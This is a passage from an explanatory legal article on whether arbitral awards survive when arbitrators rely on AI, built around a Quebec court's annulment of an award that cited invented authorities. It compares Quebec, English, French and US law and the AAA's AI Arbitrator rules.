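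The health authority argued that, without an expert witness, the court could not find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, and anyone could look up the reference numbers. Every legal authority Jeanniot relied on was invented. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot's decision-making authority had passed to the tool and that he had given up his role of checking the result.

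When a Quebec court finds a breach, it also considers how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award before deciding whether to annul the award. The invented cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that a proper check would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan found that the breach probably had an important effect on the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

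Jeanniot gave a different explanation to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication quoted by Mayer Brown. He said he had reached his own view of the facts and the contract and written the award himself before asking a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, AI did not decide anything, and "delegation" is a poor description. Invented citations are equally likely whether an arbitrator lets AI decide the case or decides it alone and then uses AI to add authorities.

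The annulment is easier to defend as a response to Jeanniot's failure to check his sources. Even by his own account, he presented five authorities as the legal basis for his award without opening any of them. A search for real cases might have turned up the 120-day decision, which would have helped him, or a case that went against his conclusion. Osman lost a claim worth over a million dollars without anyone finding out whether real cases supported that result.

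### What arbitrators may still use AI for

Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and compared it to the researchers and clerks who already help decision-makers. He noted that lawyers use language models to summarise documents, find relevant ones in gigabytes of data, transcribe recordings, do legal research and polish existing text. An award might still stand if it contained some wrong references, or if its author used AI only slightly or on a minor point.

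Lawyers have read the ruling differently. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* takes it to mean that AI may assist the arbitrator but not replace them. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* adds that drafting with AI would not by itself have led the court to set the award aside if Jeanniot had checked his authorities. Blake (2026) takes a much stricter view in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. The judgment gives her some support, because Sheehan wrote that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision without delegating that task to anyone. But he also said expressly that his conclusion did not condemn every award written with AI, which is hard to reconcile with a ban.

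One of Sheehan's reasons for caution is out of date. He said computer programs are too rigid for decisions that call for discretion because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result. That description fits rule-based expert systems better than recent language models.

In the American counterpart, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of combining claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 that a federal court otherwise requires. The court therefore never ruled on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT or whether it would have mattered. A cheap AI draft is most tempting for small awards. The same threshold would keep many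 of those out of federal court, and the losing parties would have to try a state court.

### An accurate draft that nobody read

Jeanniot's award was easy to attack because its citations were false. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the award contained no hallucinations.

Suppose instead that the roofer and the contractor go to an ordinary arbitration and choose the arbitrator themselves, without agreeing to any use of AI. The arbitrator uploads the file to a language model, which drafts an award for the contractor. The draft cites three real cases correctly and gives a sensible reason why an email to a site manager is not notice. The arbitrator signs it without reading it.

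If the roofer could prove this, most of Sheehan's reasoning would favour him. The person he chose to decide the dispute did not decide it. Nobody tested a first impression by writing reasons, and the award does not reflect any arbitrator's opinion. Jeanniot, by his own account, at least made up his own mind, so this breach is worse than his. The roofer could also cite the Court of Appeal case in which an award was void because it lacked the reasons the parties had agreed it should give, which suggests that some failures count whether or not the result was right.

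The contractor would answer that the breach changed nothing. Quebec courts overlook a formal irregularity that caused no serious injustice and had no effect on the result. If a careful arbitrator would have found for him too, annulling the award would only make both men pay for a second arbitration with the same result. It would also encourage losing parties to accuse their arbitrators of using AI, which would undo much of the benefit of a final decision.

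This answer is good when the dispute has only one reasonable outcome, but it is weaker here because a draft can be accurate in every detail and still choose one side of an open question. Another arbitrator might well have decided that an email to the man in charge of the site was enough notice. The roofer paid for a specific person's judgement on that question and did not get it. So a court should annul an award that the arbitrator signed without reading if the case was close, and could reasonably let it stand if the case was clear.

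Other legal systems would approach the case differently. The last column of this table contains predictions, since no court in these places is known to have ruled on an accurate AI draft that nobody read.

| Law | What the loser has to show | Likely result if the draft was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | A serious breach of the agreed procedure, weighed with its effect on the award | Uncertain |
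| England | A serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice | Stands, unless the arbitrator might well have decided differently |
| France | That AI, and not the arbitrator, really decided the case | Annulled, because only a natural person may act as arbitrator |
| United States (federal law) | That the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or was biased | Uncertain, because judges seldom set awards aside |

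Mayer Brown describes the English and French rules. David Horton of the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award under American law. If he is right, an award based on an accurate AI draft would be even harder to overturn, unless someone could prove that the arbitrator had not read it.

The roofer's main difficulty would be proving that the arbitrator delegated the decision. The award's text wouldn't show it, because models can write like lawyers and many lawyers now use them to write. An award that arrived 20 minutes after the last document would look suspicious, but an arbitrator can wait a week before sending it. The model's records might show when he asked for a draft and what he did with it, if the roofer could get them. Questioning him about the case, as one might question the Nevada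 referee, would be a better test, but the secrecy of deliberations is an obstacle. Sheehan used that secrecy as a reason why an arbitrator may not delegate, but it also makes delegation hard to detect.

Sheehan did discuss some cases where a court had evidence about who decided. The health authority had cited Federal Court rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Applicants had complained that using the tool was unfair, and they lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. Chinook contains no AI and only displays the file, but the rulings suggest that an arbitrator who keeps notes of his own thinking could defend a sound award against a false accusation. A rule requiring such notes would help honest arbitrators more than the roofer, because an arbitrator who doesn't read drafts could have AI write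 the notes too.

### Would an AI Arbitrator award survive?

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns that a party who loses under the AAA's system might claim that the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI. The obvious defence is that parties to an AI Arbitrator case agree in advance that a machine will make the preliminary decision. The Quebec court annulled Jeanniot's award because he had departed from the procedure the parties had agreed on. In an AI Arbitrator case, Sheehan's respect for the parties' choice is therefore an argument for enforcing the award.

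His other reasons also apply less strongly. The AI system, not the roofer, picked the arbitrator, so the roofer has less reason to complain about not getting the benefit of that person's experience. The arbitrator also works on the list of issues before he sees a draft, which gives him an early chance to think for himself. But he starts from the AI system's list, so automation bias may affect him before he reaches the award.

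But the parties consent to a machine's preliminary decision only on the condition that a human reviews, validates and finalises it. An arbitrator who signs the draft without reading it breaks that promise, as Jeanniot broke his. On the Quebec court's approach, the roofer's consent would protect an award that a machine wrote and a person checked, but not one that a person signed without checking. A French court might be stricter and ask who really decided, even if the arbitrator had read the whole draft.

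The roofer would find it even harder than in an ordinary arbitration to prove that the arbitrator had not read the draft. The platform could presumably record how long the arbitrator had the file open and what he changed. But the parties never see the draft, and under the AAA's rules they promise not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses in any court case about the arbitration. A party can request copies of documents from the platform, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential. Most of these rules have good reasons, since arbitrators would be reluctant to serve if every loser could question them under oath. Together, though, they leave only the AAA in a position to notice an arbitrator who signs whatever the AI drafts.

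The AAA could address this fairly easily by saving each draft with the final award and letting a judge compare the two in private if a party challenges the award. Two safeguards that could help courts, a provisional decision before the draft and test cases with planted errors, would work here too. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a symposium where practitioners also wanted tribunals to be more open about how they use AI. Disclosure would tell the roofer that AI had helped, but he would still have to trust that the arbitrator had done the reading.

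In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Such a law would make it clearly unlawful for an arbitrator to sign an AI-drafted award without reading it, but the losing party would still have to prove that nobody had read it. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written.

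The Federal Arbitration Act might even allow parties to do without a human arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that Congress was certainly not thinking about robot arbitrators when it passed the law in 1925. She considers it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no person had approved, but she also asks whether it should if the parties agreed to it. A roofer and a contractor who knowingly chose a machine's award at a lower price would be better off than if they paid for a human arbitrator who only signed the machine's award, because they would at least know what they were getting.
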